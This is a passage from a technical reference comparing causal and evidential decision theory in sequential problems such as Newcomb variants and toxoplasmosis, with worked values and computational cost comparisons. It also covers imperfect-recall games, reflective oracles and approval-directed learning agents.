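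They regard time inconsistency as bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. To avoid it, they fix the date at which the agent stops caring about rewards and compute values backwards from there. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead, by contrast, may revise its plan at each step merely because it now considers one later step.

The three values also differ in accuracy. If the predictor foresees what an agent will do after looking, agents that look and then take both boxes average $11,000. Only the policy-evidential forecast matches that average. The other two give $501,000 because, at the moment of looking, they don't yet include the later choice as evidence.

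### Newcomb with precommitment

In another variant, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs before the predictor makes the forecast, so signing ensures that the opaque box is full.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 | $699,000 |
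| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Evidential agents have no use for the contract, since they will take one box anyway. A CDT agent signs it, because without the contract it would take both boxes, which it values at $501,000, and with the contract it gets $700,000. The plan is time consistent, because after signing the agent gets $1,000,000 from one box and $999,000 from both.

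The causal agent would pay even more if it forecast the prediction better. The figure of $501,000 is based on the box being full half the time. An agent that knows the predictor will foresee it taking both boxes should expect only $11,000 without the contract, so it should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for it. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, the agent should pay nothing, because signing can no longer affect what they contain.

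### Sequential toxoplasmosis

The two evidential values lead to different choices in a longer version of the kitten problem. Half of all agents have the parasite. An agent can first see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes the risk of illness. If an infected agent skips the doctor, it falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. From there the problem is the same as before. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with 0.2. Petting adds 1 to utility and illness subtracts 10.

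An evidential agent of either kind would leave the kitten alone, so it compares seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, with skipping the doctor and leaving the kitten alone.

An action-evidential agent reasons that 40 per cent of agents that skip the doctor fall ill immediately and 60 per cent meet a kitten. Of those that meet a kitten and refrain from petting it, 1 in 21 has the parasite. Skipping is therefore worth

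0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3

and the agent sees the doctor.

A policy-evidential agent also conditions, from the start, on the fact that it would leave a kitten alone. This lowers its probability of immediate illness from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32. For this agent, skipping is worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5

so it stays at home. (The paper prints 20/31 for the probability of immediate illness, but its own sum uses 10/31, and Leike and Everitt's code also returns −110/31.)

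The code gives causal values of −4 for seeing the doctor, −4.4 for skipping and petting, and −5 for skipping and refraining. A population would also average −5 if someone taught all its members to skip the doctor and leave kittens alone.

### An action that does nothing

The policy-evidential result depends on the probability the model gives to an action that has no consequences. The model requires an action at every step, so an agent that has fallen ill must still choose between two actions, neither of which affects anything. The policy names one of them, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The rest of this subsection is this reference's own calculation of what happens if that probability, q, is different.

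Among agents that skip the doctor, 40 per cent fall ill immediately and then act as the policy says with probability q. The other 60 per cent meet a kitten, and 70 per cent of these refrain from petting it. The two outcomes therefore have weights of 0.4q and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Since 0.02 of the 0.42 belongs to infected agents, skipping is worth

−10 × (0.4q + 0.02) / (0.4q + 0.42)

| q | P(ill immediately), given the policy | Value of skipping | Better choice |
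|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −1.3 | Skip |
| 0.5 (the paper's figure) | 0.32 | −3.5 | Skip |
| 0.62 | 0.37 | −4.0 | About equal |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | −4.3 | Doctor |
| 1 | 0.49 | −5.1 | Doctor |

If an ill agent has only one possible action, q is 1 and the agent should see the doctor. In the paper's version, conditioning on the policy makes illness less likely only because the idle action has a lower probability (0.5) than refraining from petting a kitten (0.7). When q is 1, following the policy is instead weak evidence of infection, because 84 per cent of infected agents follow it, compared with 80 per cent of healthy ones.

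Adding pointless options has the opposite effect. Suppose an ill agent picks one of ten magazines to read in bed, each with probability 0.1. The agent's policy specifies one of them, and skipping the doctor is now worth −1.3.

Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that an agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. They reply that most such plans are not time consistent, because once it rained the agent would usually prefer a different action. This reply doesn't cover choices between actions the agent likes equally well. For example, an ill agent has no reason to prefer one magazine to another, so a plan to read the least popular one is time consistent and still makes illness look less likely.

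The paper informally describes policy-evidential agents as updating on "the kind of agent I am", but its formula conditions on the agent's actual actions matching the policy. A match is more likely in histories where the agent has few choices or where the planned choices are common, so these histories gain weight even if they provide no evidence about the agent's character.

Suppose the model instead gave each agent a lasting disposition towards kittens, and that 20 per cent of infected agents and 80 per cent of healthy ones were disposed to refrain. An agent that conditioned on being disposed to refrain would give infection a probability of 0.2. Skipping would then be worth −2, whatever the agent did when ill. The paper's verdict still holds on this reading, but its figure of −3.5 measures a different quantity.

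### Hidden state or chance?

The causal value also depends on how the model is written. As in the one-step formulas, treating the hidden state as chance can change the causal values but not the evidential ones, which depend only on the joint probabilities of actions and outcomes.

In the one-step kitten problem, for example, a modeller could leave out the parasite and say only that illness follows petting with probability 0.8 and refraining with probability 0.2. The causal values would then be −7 and −2, the same as the evidential ones. The association between petting and illness originally came from the self-model, which the do-operator deletes. It now comes from the factor for how outcomes follow from actions, which the operator keeps.

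With the same change to the sequential problem, skipping the doctor has a causal value of −4.3 (previously −5) if the agent refrains from petting and −6.1 (previously −4.4) if it pets. A CDT agent still sees the doctor, but it would now leave a kitten alone if it met one.

With only one hidden state, the causal and action-evidential values are always equal, but the policy-evidential value can differ from both. In the example it remains −3.5 because the agent's later actions still carry information about the outcomes they respond to.

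An experiment could distinguish between the two models of the kitten problem. If a coin toss determined who petted the kitten, the original model predicts equal rates of illness in the two groups, while the simplified model predicts rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Where nobody can run such an experiment, the causal value depends on a judgement about what was already settled when the agent acted.

### When does a simulated choice become evidence?

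All three value functions treat the agent's past actions as evidence, since the history h includes them. Oddly, this means that even the causal value treats earlier simulated actions as evidence when the agent simulates more than one step. Suppose that Newcomb's boxes pay out one step late, after a further action that does nothing. When the simulation reaches the payout, the choice of boxes is already part of the simulated history, so the formula weights the hidden state by P(s | took one box) or P(s | took both). By this reference's own calculation, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so an agent that uses the paper's causal value takes one box.

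Few causal theorists would accept that a short delay should change the choice. They could avoid this result by treating every simulated action as an intervention for the rest of the simulation. The agent would then take both boxes again. But once it had actually taken them, it would count its choice as evidence that the opaque box was empty, so its beliefs would differ from those it had planned with.

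Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, bases an argument against CDT on this change. While an agent is making a choice, CDT ignores what that choice is evidence for, but the same evidence matters for later decisions. Ahmed concludes that there are possible sequences of choices in which an agent who follows CDT is guaranteed a loss. He attributes this loss to the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own options, from which they cannot see, or should ignore, connections that an observer can see.

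### Newcomb Insurance

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, discusses an example of his in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the opaque box's contents, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

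| Choice and bet | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time an agent following CDT bets, it has already chosen its boxes and the predictor is almost certainly right about that choice, so the agent bets "right". This puts its result in the first or third row. But whatever the predictor forecast, the fourth row is $50 better than the first, and the second row is $50 better than the third. The agent is therefore certain to end up $50 worse off than it would have been with a different sequence of choices.

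A common argument for two-boxing is that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that a particular alternative would leave it better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences. EDT violates it too, since an evidential agent takes one box and bets "right", but evidential theorists never relied on the principle.

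The commentary replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Likewise, an agent choosing boxes cannot also choose how it will bet. It knows it will bet "right", so if it expects to take one box, it also expects that taking both would lower its total from $125 to $25.

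The commentary acknowledges that the result is strange. The agent learns nothing about the world between the choice and the bet, and its preferences stay the same. Yet if it made both decisions at once, CDT would recommend betting "wrong", provided the predictor cannot foresee how the agent will resolve indecision.

*More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz's sequel to the commentary, adds a fair coin that the agent can toss to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor cannot foresee the result. An agent that could bind itself to a plan would toss the coin and bet "wrong", for an average of $75. An agent that chooses step by step can take one box and bet "right", for $125. Schwarz explains that the ability to choose a whole plan is bad news here, because the predictor is then less likely to have filled the box.

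Schwarz's example depends on a particular version of CDT. Taking one box and taking both are each stable at the first step, meaning an agent that expects to make either choice has no reason to switch. Schwarz favours the stable option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. This conditional expected utility is an evidential value, which his version of CDT uses to choose among options that have already passed a causal test.

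### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In Newcomb Insurance, the agent does worse than it might have, but it can still end up with more money than it started with. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which an agent following CDT loses money it could have kept by doing nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The box the buyer takes therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

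An agent following CDT buys a box anyway. Whatever the seller predicted, she filled at least one box, so the agent must believe that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. Buying that box then has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Suppose this sale takes place on Tuesday. The seller makes her prediction on Monday, then offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The agent predicts its Tuesday purchase as it would any other event, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. It therefore pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

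The effect depends on how the agent values its future choices. Under Everitt and colleagues' causal value, an agent simulating Tuesday's choice on Monday would also treat that choice as an intervention. It would expect to gain at least $0.50 from buying a box, so it would refuse to pay the fee. It would then buy a box and lose $0.25 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above one half is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. A causal theorist might object that no seller could predict the agent well enough, but would have to deny that she could reach even that accuracy. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, for instance, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The agent still expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Tossing a coin would make the agent unpredictable, but a seller who could see it toss the coin could leave both boxes empty.

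Another reply is to change CDT so that on Tuesday the agent follows the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the fee but makes the agent's choice depend on irrelevant earlier decisions, as Oesterheld and Conitzer show with a different example. On Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box on Saturday because on Thursday, before the scan, it would have had a causal reason to commit to one-boxing. If its first decision had come after the scan, it would have taken both boxes.

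Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting the agent use several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the least favourable one. Each of the seller's boxes is probably empty under one of these distributions, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes an agent that picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has left empty the box she expects the agent to end up with, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that. If x is the agent's probability that it will keep its first box, keeping it has a causal value of 100x − 100 and swapping has a causal value of 100x − 60, so the agent always swaps. If the prediction is right, the agent has paid $60 for an empty box. Gallow argues that causal theorists can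 escape this result with a better account of when a choice among a few options counts as part of a larger decision. Schwarz, discussing the case with him, finds the case worrying if the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent will end up acting.

Evidential agents also change their plans predictably. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an agent following EDT would pay to commit to one-boxing before seeing them, but would take both after seeing them if it hadn't committed. They consider this less serious because seeing the boxes removes the evidential link between the agent's choice and their contents, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

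Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which an agent following EDT predictably earns less than one following CDT, and argues that one can find such cases against almost any theory. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) reaches the more general result that, under the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent, every other decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent too.

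## What does each kind of projection cost to compute?

The arguments so far do not account for the computing time a real agent needs for each forecast. That time depends mostly on the form of the agent's model. Evidential projection takes somewhat more time than causal projection if the agent has an explicit causal model, and much less if it has a model trained to predict recorded behaviour. Calculations in this section without a named source are original to this reference.

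### With an explicit causal model

In the kitten problem, an agent can compute either projection exactly by adding up two terms, one for each hidden state. If the hidden state is something like an opponent's whole hand and plan, there are too many possibilities to add up, so the agent has to sample.

For a causal projection, the agent draws n hidden states from P(s) and simulates every action in each of them. It can reuse the draws across actions because P(s) doesn't depend on the action. With K actions, it needs n draws and n × K simulated outcomes.

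Reusing the draws also makes the comparison between actions more precise. Petting the kitten is better than refraining by 1 whether or not the agent is infected, so a single draw is enough to rank the two options. That draw gives a poor estimate of their values (−9 and −10, or 1 and 0, when the true values are −4 and −5), but the agent needs only the ranking. One draw is also enough in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either hidden state.

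For an evidential projection, the agent can use the same draws s₁, …, sₙ, but it must weight each one by the self-model's probability of the action:

V(a) ≈ Σᵢ P(a | sᵢ) · V(sᵢ, a) / Σᵢ P(a | sᵢ)

This adds n × K queries to the self-model. They take very little compute if the self-model is a table of probabilities, and a great deal if the agent has to simulate its own reasoning.

With a single draw, the weight cancels and the agent ranks its options as a causal agent would. The evidence its choice provides affects the estimate only if the draws include both hidden states. In the kitten problem and in Newcomb's problem, eight draws all give the same state with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. Whenever they include both states, the agent gets the correct evidential ranking, so it misranks its options less than 1 per cent of the time.

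### Discarding and weighting

A cruder method is to run the whole model, including the self-model's choice of action, and keep only the runs in which it chooses the action under consideration. On average this keeps a share P(a) of the runs, where P(a) is the probability that the self-model gives the action. The method therefore takes a lot of computation when the agent considers an action it rarely takes. If P(a) is 0.001, the agent needs on average 100,000 runs to keep a hundred. If the options are about equally likely, no runs are wasted, since each run that the agent discards for one option counts towards another.

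Weighting keeps every draw, but a draw with a tiny weight adds little information. Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision. Its ratio to the actual number of draws is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight.

| Problem | Weights in the two hidden states | Square of the average | Average of the squares | Effective share |
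|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxoplasmosis | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.25 | (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34 | 74% |
| Newcomb, 1% error | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.25 | (0.9801 + 0.0001) / 2 = 0.4901 | 51% |

An evidential agent therefore needs about 1.4 times as many draws in the kitten problem, and twice as many in Newcomb's problem, to match the precision of equally weighted draws.

The effective share can also be written as

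1 / (1 + Σₛ [P(s | a) − P(s)]² / P(s))

The bracketed term also appeared in the gap between the evidential and causal values of an action. Weighting requires no extra computation if the choice is no evidence about the hidden state, as when an action is equally rare in every hidden state, but it requires more as the choice becomes more informative. If the agent takes an action only in a hidden state of probability 0.001, the effective share is 0.001, and weighting is no better than discarding.

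*Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) proves that reasoning is equally hard in formal languages for purely probabilistic statements and in those that can also express causal ones. In both, allowing conditional probabilities makes the problem as hard as reasoning about arbitrary polynomials, whereas reasoning about simple probabilities is only as hard as reasoning about formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". These results concern the difficulty of reasoning from stated assumptions, so they don't determine how many draws a simulation needs.

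### With a model trained on recorded behaviour

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a record from the items before it. One trained on records of actions and outcomes computes P(outcome | history, action), so an evidential projection takes one query per action. The records must describe agents like the one using the model, or that agent will delude itself as the novice did in the prize-or-frog problem.

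A causal projection takes more computation, because the trained model contains no separate factor P(a | s) that the agent could delete. One solution is for the agent to sample a description of the hidden facts, s, from the model, append the action and have the model predict the outcome. Averaging the forecasts over many samples approximates Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s), the causal formula. A hundred samples require a hundred descriptions of the hidden state and a hundred forecasts for each action, whereas the evidential projection needs one query. The method is correct only if the description covers everything that influenced both the recorded actions and the outcomes, which requires knowledge of the causal structure.

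Alternatively, a designer can train the model to treat its own actions as interventions, using the counterfactual teaching described earlier. Ortega and colleagues recommend using two different symbols for the same item, one for when the agent chose it and one for when the agent observed it. A history of three yes-or-no items then has 4³ = 64 versions instead of 2³ = 8, and a history of ten has 1,048,576 instead of 1,024. If the agent always acts at fixed points in the record, training needs to cover only a fraction of these versions. In a conversation, however, either party might produce any given word, so training has to cover each word in both roles. After this training, a causal forecast also takes a single query.

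An agent that needs to choose an action but not to know each option's value can skip most of the sampling. Ortega and colleagues note that the sum over hidden states may be too large to compute, while Thompson sampling needs only one draw of the hidden state and one of the action.

### Conditioning on a whole policy

Planning several steps ahead takes more computation for both projections, but the increase is largest for the policy-evidential value, where the agent's whole future policy counts as evidence.

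Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then receives one of two possible observations. With three steps, it has to decide what to do at the start, after each of the two possible first observations, and after each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations and 2⁷ = 128 policies.

| Steps | Situations | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
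| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |

An agent that commits to a policy in advance may have to score every possible policy as a whole. It cannot always choose an action for each situation separately, because a planned choice in one situation can be evidence about what happens in another.

A time-consistent agent can avoid this search by working backwards. It chooses its last action for every possible history, then the action before that, and so on. Its earlier actions are not yet fixed, so it has to consider 16 histories at the last step, 4 at the second and 1 at the first. With two actions for each history, it computes 42 values.

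For the causal and action-evidential values, the forecast of the next outcome doesn't depend on later choices. The policy-evidential forecast also requires the probability that the agent will follow the rest of its policy. In the doctor example from Everitt and colleagues, an action-evidential agent that considers skipping the doctor needs only the probability of skipping, 0.5. A policy-evidential agent has to add up three histories that match its policy:

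- infected, meets a kitten and refrains from petting it: 0.01
- infected, falls ill immediately and takes the idle action named in the policy: 0.10
- healthy, meets a kitten and refrains: 0.20

The total is 0.31. If the agent estimated the forecasts by discarding runs, it would keep 31 per cent of the runs instead of 50 per cent.

The agent can compute such totals as it works backwards by storing, for each history and hidden state, the probability that its remaining actions will match the policy. This multiplies the storage by the number of hidden states but avoids searching through all the policies. The agent also has to look ahead to the end before it can forecast even the first outcome.

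Sampling becomes less efficient as plans get longer. Suppose a new hidden fact influences the agent's action at each of ten steps, with the same probabilities as in the toxoplasmosis example. The effective share of the sample is 0.735 at each step, and these shares multiply, so weighting complete runs leaves an effective sample of 0.735¹⁰, or about 5 per cent of the original. With the 1 per cent error rate from Newcomb's problem, it leaves about 0.1 per cent.

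### Agents that forget

Complexity theory compares problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with their size. Several complexity results concern agents with *imperfect recall*, which forget things they once knew. For example, an AI system may delete private data after using it, or run as many copies that share no memory. Such an agent may face the same situation twice without being able to tell. Its choice on one visit is then evidence about its choice on the other, just as one twin's choice is evidence about the other twin's.

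*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines one equilibrium for causal decision theory and another for evidential decision theory. In both, the agent has no reason to change its plan in any situation. An evidential agent considering a change assumes it would make the same change on every visit to that situation, while a causal agent assumes it would change only the present choice.

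The paper's example is a driver who passes three identical-looking exits and forgets whether she has passed one before. If she continues with probability c and exits with probability e = 1 − c, her expected utility is 6c²e, so she gets 6 only by leaving at the third exit. The paper's story puts her home at the second exit, but the formula puts it at the third. Always exiting is a causal equilibrium because if she continued just once, she would leave at the second exit and still get nothing. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit would give her 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75. Her best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives her 8/9.

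A causal equilibrium is easier to check than an evidential one. The value of changing the action probabilities at a single visit is linear in the new probabilities, so the agent only has to test each action on its own. The value of changing them at every visit is a polynomial, and Tewolde and colleagues know of no easy way to check an evidential equilibrium in general.

Evidential equilibria are also generally harder to find than causal ones. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding an evidential equilibrium is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). An agent can find an approximate causal equilibrium in polynomial time if it doesn't need extreme precision. The 2024 paper shows that the same is true of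 evidential equilibria if the number of actions in each situation is limited. With several players, a causal equilibrium always exists, but an evidential one may not, and deciding whether one does is very hard.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that causal equilibria are in general "strictly easier to find and decide" than evidential ones, given standard assumptions in complexity theory, and ask whether causal reasoning therefore suits agents with limited computing power. Such an agent could end up with a lower payoff, however. The driver's best plan is also a causal equilibrium, but a search that stops at the first one it finds may leave her with 0 instead of 8/9. If an agent never meets the same situation twice in one run, causal and evidential equilibria coincide, so they are equally hard to find.

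In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems of this kind. A commercial solver failed to find the best possible plan on all but tiny problems, while methods for finding causal equilibria worked on much larger ones. The fastest of these methods was *regret matching*, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far. It often beat standard gradient methods by orders of magnitude. The experiment compares finding causal equilibria with finding the best plan, but an evidential agent's task is the same as finding the best plan only if the agent has a single situation to plan for.

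### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

An agent cannot compute an evidential projection for an action it gives probability zero, and if the probability is very small, small errors can change the projection a lot. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives two-boxing a probability of 0.001. If it overestimates the probability that it takes both boxes and the opaque one is full by 0.0001, its probability of a full box given two-boxing rises by 0.1, and the evidential value of two-boxing rises by $100,000.

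A common remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent acts at random in a small share of cases. If it explores 1 per cent of the time, spread evenly over ten options, every option has a probability of at least 0.001. The method of discarding runs would then still need up to a thousand runs for each one kept. The agent also has to carry out some bad actions. When it faces the same choice many times, as with slot machines, it also learns about the world from them, but in a single decision they serve only to make the formula work.

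Exploration can also change the answer. Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones, and the agent normally takes one box. When exploration makes it take both, the opaque box is full, so the agent records $1,001,000 for two boxes and $1,000,000 for one. It switches to two-boxing. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent records $1,000 for two boxes and nothing for one, so it never switches back. Because the random choices work like an experimenter's interventions, an agent that conditions on its actions ends up with the causal recommendation. It could leave the exploratory choices out of its records, but then it would have no data on the option it never chooses deliberately.

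Deliberation is another source of uncertainty. Until the agent has finished thinking, it might still find a good argument for any of its options, so none has probability zero. This source of uncertainty requires no random actions, but the projection then depends on how far the agent has got in its thinking when it computes the probabilities.

A causal projection deletes the self-model, so the agent can forecast the outcomes of an action it is certain not to take. It still needs to know how they follow from that action. A chess agent can get this knowledge from the rules, even for a move that nobody has ever played. Under either projection, an agent that learns only from its own past has no information about an action it has never tried.

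### Simulating one's own deliberation

An agent might try to build its self-model by simulating its own reasoning. A complete simulation includes the step at which the agent simulates itself, which includes the same step again, and so on without end. The agent can stop after a few levels and guess, but even this takes a lot of computation. If each deliberation simulates a further deliberation for each of ten options, three levels require 10³ = 1,000 simulations at the innermost level.

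A causal agent avoids this regress if nobody else is predicting it. Otherwise the regress returns in its world model, because the agent has to predict someone who is predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues describe how a simple learner fails for this reason. Two players each start with a list of policies the other might have, and each computes its best reply. That reply may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may then be missing from the first player's list. To avoid this, the players need lists that already contain the best replies to those lists.

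*Reflective oracles* are an idealised solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than one half?", even if the program consults the oracle. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below the stated figure, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the prediction. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. An agent inclined to defy any forecast of its choice can therefore have a consistent self-model, as long as the forecast is a probability.

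No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers outright. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one such oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers. The program need not detect how close its current guess is, so an agent with a deadline has no guarantee that the guess is accurate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that some reflective oracles are not limit computable. It also describes the assumption that all players in a game use the same oracle as hard to justify. The assumption is more natural for an agent predicting itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings.

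Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative called the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use it. They prove that it exists, but this result is also far from a practical program.

Many agents can do something much simpler and estimate, from records of their own behaviour and without simulating themselves, how much more likely an action is in one hidden state than in another. The evidential projection depends only on this ratio, because any common factor cancels. In the kitten problem, probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 would give the same answer as 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate can also be rough. If the agent believed the ratio was 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 for each option, the evidential values would be −5.7 for petting and −3.3 for refraining, and it would still refrain.

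### When is the added work worth it?

An agent that already has one projection should compute a more expensive one if

p × G > C

where p is the probability that the new projection will change its choice, G is the average gain if it does, and C is the cost of computing it, in the same units as G. For example, a 1 per cent chance of gaining $50 justifies spending up to 50 cents. If the agent expects to face the same choice N times and can reuse the answer, it can spend N times as much.

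C is hard to quantify. None of the works discussed here compares the running times of causal and evidential projection on the same task. Everitt and colleagues implemented all three of their sequential rules but report no running times, and the experiments with imperfect recall measured searches for a plan. The ratios above are based on counts of draws and queries, and the time each of these takes depends on the model.

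The size of G may depend on which theory the agent uses to measure it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that switches from two boxes to one gains $979,000 by the evidential standard, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching would justify spending about $98. The switch loses $1,000 by the causal standard, so the agent should spend nothing. The theories agree about self-delusion. In the prize-or-frog problem, an agent that turns down a sure 0.9 to open a box worth 0 on average loses 0.9 by both standards. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it is making this mistake, it should give up as much as 0.09 to find out.

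An agent can sometimes tell that p is zero without computing the second projection. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that learning of any one choice could shift between hidden states, and let R be the largest difference that the hidden state makes to the value of an action. Each action's evidential value then differs from its causal value by at most δ × R. If one action's causal value exceeds every other action's by more than 2 × δ × R, that action also has the highest evidential value.

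In the kitten problem, R is 10 and petting leads by 1. If an agent is sure its choice could shift its probability of infection by at most 0.04, it can skip the evidential projection, because 2 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.8, which is less than the lead. With the original statistics, the shift is 0.3 and the product is 6, so the agent has to compute the projection. In Newcomb's problem, R is $1,000,000 and the lead is $1,000, so the agent can skip the evidential projection only if its choice would shift the probability of a full box by less than 0.0005.

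## Which kind of projection do trained agents and people end up using?

A designer who writes out an agent's decision formula can choose between the two projections. But many agents learn from rewards how to choose, and their code contains neither P(outcome | a) nor P(outcome | do(a)). Whether such an agent acts as CDT or EDT recommends can depend on who scores its actions and when, and on what other agents know about it.

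It is hard to tell from performance on ordinary tasks which projection an agent uses. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2018) compared two agents learning which treatment cures a simulated patient. One computed P(cure | do(treatment)) from a causal model, and the other used Q-learning, a standard method that only tracks the rewards of its actions. They earned similar average rewards over 100 and 200 rounds. Telling the projections apart requires cases where they recommend different choices.

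### Agents that seek an overseer's approval

An *approval-directed agent* chooses the action that it expects its overseer, a person or a program, to score highest. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) models reinforcement learning this way, with the reward function as the overseer. He assumes that the score R is the overseer's estimate of the outcome's utility U.

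The agent forecasts its score using either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]. The overseer estimates the utility using either E[U | a, o] or E[U | do(a), o], where o is what she has observed of the results. The agent and the overseer may follow different decision theories.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand. The expected scores are as follows.

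| When the overseer scores | Overseer's method | Agent's method | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After counting the money | Either | Evidential | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| After counting the money | Either | Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |
| Before seeing any result | Evidential | Either | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| Before seeing any result | Causal | Either | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |

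If the overseer has counted the money, her decision theory no longer matters, because both of her formulas give the amount she counted. The agent is then forecasting the money itself, and its own decision theory determines what it does.

If the overseer scores the action before seeing any result, the agent's decision theory doesn't affect its choice. The score depends only on the action and how the overseer evaluates it. No hidden fact influences both the action and the score, so the agent's causal and evidential forecasts of the score are equal. An agent that follows causal decision theory will take one box if its overseer gives one-boxing 900,000 points, because taking one box causes it to get those points.

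In this second case, an overseer who follows CDT can't both score the agent accurately and teach it to take both boxes. Causal theorists agree that someone who has just taken one box probably has the million, so the overseer's most accurate estimate of the utility is 900,000. But if she awards that score, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To make it take both, she has to award 500,000 points for one-boxing, knowing that this is too low. Oesterheld thinks she would probably care more about getting the agent to choose correctly than about scoring it accurately.

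Real overseers may see only some results. Suppose a causal overseer counts the money in a random fraction f of cases and otherwise scores only the action. An evidential agent expects one-boxing to score 799,000 more when she counts the money and 1,000 less when she doesn't. It therefore takes one box if 799,000f > 1,000(1 − f), or f > 1/800. Even rare inspections can thus lead the agent to act against the overseer's theory. Similarly, a causal agent with an evidential overseer takes one box unless she counts the money in more than 799/800 of cases.

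Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory should have her score actions before she learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. They leave out non-causal links between copies, though he expects the results to extend to those links. He leaves open which decision theory, if any, existing learning algorithms follow.

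### Learning when others know the policy

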